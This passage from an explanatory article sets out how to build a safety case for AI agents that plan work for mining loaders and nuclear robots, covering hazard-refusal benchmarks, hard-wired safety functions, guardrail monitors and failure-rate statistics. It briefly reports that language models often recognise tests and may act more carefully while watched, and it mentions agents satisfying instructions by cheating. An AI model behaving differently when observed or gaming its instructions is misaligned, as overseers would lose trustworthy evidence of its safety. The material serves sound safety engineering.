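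Older agents refused less often. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes SafeAgentBench, a benchmark on which the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks. The two sets of results come from different scenes and instructions, so comparing them doesn't show how fast agents have improved, but today's best agents probably refuse more often.

*Look Before You Jump In* tested eight vision-language-action models, which almost never refused a task. They caused little harm, but only because they could rarely do the tasks, and they became more harmful after extra training taught them how. A buyer could easily mistake this incompetence for caution. *HazardArena* (2026) separates the two by testing robots on pairs of scenes, one safe and one dangerous, that need identical movements. A robot that completes the safe task and declines the dangerous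 one has recognised the hazard, but failing at both gives no evidence about its caution.

All of these hazard tests used household or tabletop scenes. *SayDo* reports that language models have often recognised that researchers were testing them. An agent that recognises a test may be more careful during it than at work.

### A general planner under a simple safety function

A site that is unwilling to use a general agent freely can still let the agent plan while relying on a separate, simpler device to prevent harm. The whiskers on the hypothetical pond robot work this way, as does the strong container that British regulators discussed for a robotic glovebox.

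For the loader at the crusher, the system would have three layers:

1. The agent reads the instruction and decides what to do next.
2. A conventional or pretrained controller turns each step into steering, speed and bucket movements.
3. A safety function, with its own scanner and relay, cuts the drive if anyone comes within the loader's stopping distance, if it goes too fast or if it crosses a boundary. The agent cannot change or override it.

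Current models are well suited to the first two layers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. The two Google models at Mercedes-Benz divided the work similarly, with one tracking the job and the other moving the arms and hands.

However, the connection between the layers needs care. When Toropov restricted GPT-6 Astra to a menu of ready-made movements with written descriptions, the model succeeded only 25% of the time on the easier test. A short menu is easier to analyse for hazards, but it may remove the flexibility that made the agent worth using.

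Speed is one reason to keep the third layer separate. The essay *Robot-Use Agents*, on an MIT website, notes that language models are slow between commands because of their thinking time and the internet connection. A loader travelling at 3 metres a second covers 15 metres during a five-second pause. A relay can act in a fraction of a second and needs no internet connection.

Such a device can prevent only the harms that its sensors can detect. It would miss all of these:

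| What happens | Why the safety function does not act |
|---|---|
| The loader digs away the foot of a bank, which later collapses onto the road | Every scoop is within the limits on speed and position |
| The agent tells a fitter by radio that the area is clear when it is not | The loader does not move |
| The agent deactivates a parked car in the control system, and a truck drives off | A different machine causes the harm |
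| The loader stops across the only way out during a fire | Stopping is the safe state |
| A nuclear robot puts a piece of waste in the wrong container | The movement looks the same as a correct one |

Some of these problems have simple remedies. The mine can withhold permission to deactivate vehicles or to tell people that an area is clear, since the agent needs neither. A survey instrument could monitor the bank for movement. The waste container problem is harder to solve, as it was for the robotic glovebox, and a person may have to confirm each placement.

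Another option is to add a learned guardrail, a second AI model that checks each planned action for danger. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes small guardrail models that matched two much larger commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at judging physical risks and can also explain the danger. Such a model might notice the undermined bank. But nobody can verify it as thoroughly as a relay, and it may fail at the same moment as the agent.

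Suppose the agent plans something dangerous in one job out of 100, and the guardrail misses one dangerous plan in 20. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous plan gets through in one job out of 2,000. But suppose dust on a shared camera causes most of the agent's dangerous plans, and the guardrail misses half of those because it receives the same images. A dangerous plan then gets through in about one job out of 200. A guardrail is worth having, but a safety case should rely on it only as far as tests show that its errors are independent of the agent's.

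### 30,000 hours without a failure

A site that relied on the agent itself would have to show how rarely it fails dangerously. If it fails at a constant average rate, the number of failure-free hours needed is

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

- *T* is the number of hours that the agent must work without a dangerous failure.
- *C* is the confidence the site wants, here 95% or 0.95.
- *λ* is the highest dangerous failure rate the site would accept, here one per 10,000 hours, or 0.0001 per hour.
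- *ln* is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from the probability, e^(−λT), that an agent failing at exactly the rate λ gets through T hours without a failure by luck. The site's operators want that probability to be at most 5%. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, T must be at least 3/λ, or about 30,000 hours.

One machine working day and night would take almost three and a half years, and 20 machines would take about two months. If the agent has one dangerous failure during that time, the total needed rises to about 47,000 hours.

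One failure per 10,000 hours is also a lenient target. At that rate, a fleet of 25 machines that each work 20 hours a day would have a dangerous failure every 20 days. If the mine wanted no more than one every ten years, it would have to show a rate 180 times lower, which would take the whole fleet 30 years of work without a dangerous failure.

The hours also have to include the dangerous conditions. Hours an agent spends working alone at night provide no evidence about how it behaves near people. If somebody is nearby for one hour in 20, collecting 30,000 hours near people takes 600,000 hours of operation. Heavy rain at a dry mine is even rarer, so the mine would have to simulate it with a water truck.

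Simulation can supply more hours, but only for conditions someone has built into the simulator. Imrie and Stefanakos, who trained York's glovebox arm in simulation, say that a safety case must justify the choice of simulator with evidence that its physics is accurate and its workspace resembles the real one.

### Does a new model reset the count?

Strictly speaking, the 30,000 hours are evidence about the old model, so a new model would need its own 30,000. Nine of the ten highest-ranked models in Playground's index were less than three months old in November 2026. A site would need 14 machines running without a break to collect 30,000 hours in three months, and a newer model would probably be available by the time they finished.

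An update can remove a common failure and introduce a rare one, and a few hundred test runs would not reveal a failure that happens once in 5,000 hours. A supplier could still object that going back to zero hours after an update is too strict, since the new model may be better at everything anybody has measured and the site may keep using a worse machine to avoid starting over. The objection is partly right. Hours logged before the update still show whether the scanner copes with dust, how often people wander into the area and whether the network is reliable. A site that froze its software for five years would also miss real safety improvements.

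A separate safety function makes the problem much smaller. Suppose the loader's function has to step in once every 10 hours and fails less than once in 1,000 times. The dangerous failures it guards against then happen less than once per 10,000 hours. Showing that the function is this reliable takes about 3,000 successful activations in a row, which a test rig that triggers it once a minute would finish in 50 hours.

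Those 50 hours of testing still count after the model changes, provided the scanner, relay and brakes stay the same and the new agent doesn't drive the loader in ways the rig never covered. The site only has to remeasure how often the agent triggers the function. If the agent triggers it 20 times in 400 hours, the site can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about once every 13 hours, which is within the limit. The site can be slightly less confident in the two results combined than in either alone, so it should run some extra activations. It should also vary the person's position, clothing and speed on the rig, because repeating an identical test 3,000 times provides little more evidence than running it once.

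The function doesn't provide this shortcut for the harms in the table above, so the site has to remove the agent's ability to cause them, give the decision to a person, or collect the required hours.

### Questions to ask before deployment

None of these tests took place at a mine or a nuclear site, so a site that wants a general agent will have to produce much of its own evidence. Gonzalez (2026), in *Autonomous mining's next challenge*, describes mining companies working on a different problem, the move from driverless trucks to coordinated fleets, which have yet to be proven at commercial scale. In Britain, Picca told Hall that ONR is trying out language models on its own paperwork, such as to simplify its guidance and help inspectors find key information in safety cases. He also said that ONR encourages trials before companies adopt a new technology as established practice.

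The order of the questions below matters, because a bad answer to an early one can save the cost of answering the rest.

1. *Does the job need an agent that plans its own steps?* The site should list its last 100 jobs of this kind and mark those that a fixed routine with one more sensor could have done. If that covers 95 of them, a person can probably do the other five.
2. *What is the worst the agent could do?* The evidence is a hazard analysis that assumes the agent will do the wrong thing. It should cover everything the machine can reach, lift or hit, every system it can log into and everyone it can give instructions to.
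3. *Which of those harms can a simple device stop?* The site needs test results for the device, proof that the agent cannot alter it, and a written list of the harms it does not cover.
4. *What prevents the others?* Each harm on that list needs a withheld permission, a person's approval or a physical change to the site. Where a person approves, the site should plant mistakes and record how many the person catches, as with the dummies near suspended trucks. If a serious harm has no entry, the site should not deploy the agent for that job.
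5. *Does the agent stop when it should?* The site should run the agent on pairs of scenes that need the same movements, one safe and one dangerous, with its own dust, lighting and machines. Only what the agent does while in control counts. Some trials should deliberately push it until it fails. Imrie told a forum of nuclear specialists that tests like this are invaluable, because they help show that the developers understand the system.
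6. *Does it keep to the instruction?* Staff should give the same instruction in several wordings, including the clipped way people talk on a radio, and then check the logs for anything the agent did that nobody asked for. They should also give it instructions that it can satisfy by cheating, such as the crusher job with a single camera.
7. *How much experience supports the claimed failure rate?* The answer should be in hours near people, for the exact version in use. The agent can begin by proposing actions while a person drives, which lets the site count its bad proposals without risk. Those hours say little about how it recovers from its own mistakes, because the person never lets it make any.
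8. *Who decides when the model changes?* Some language models run on the supplier's computers, where the supplier could replace them overnight. The contract should let the site keep a fixed version, test a new one before switching and go back to the old one. If the supplier refuses, every result from questions 5 to 7 has an expiry date that the site does not control.
9. *Could an investigator work out what happened?* The machine should record the instruction, images, plan, commands and model version, and the supplier should keep a working copy of each version that the site has used. Before deployment, the site can stage a minor incident and give the logs to somebody who wasn't there. If that person can't tell whether the agent misread the instruction or the scanner failed, the site will not be able to tell after a real accident either.
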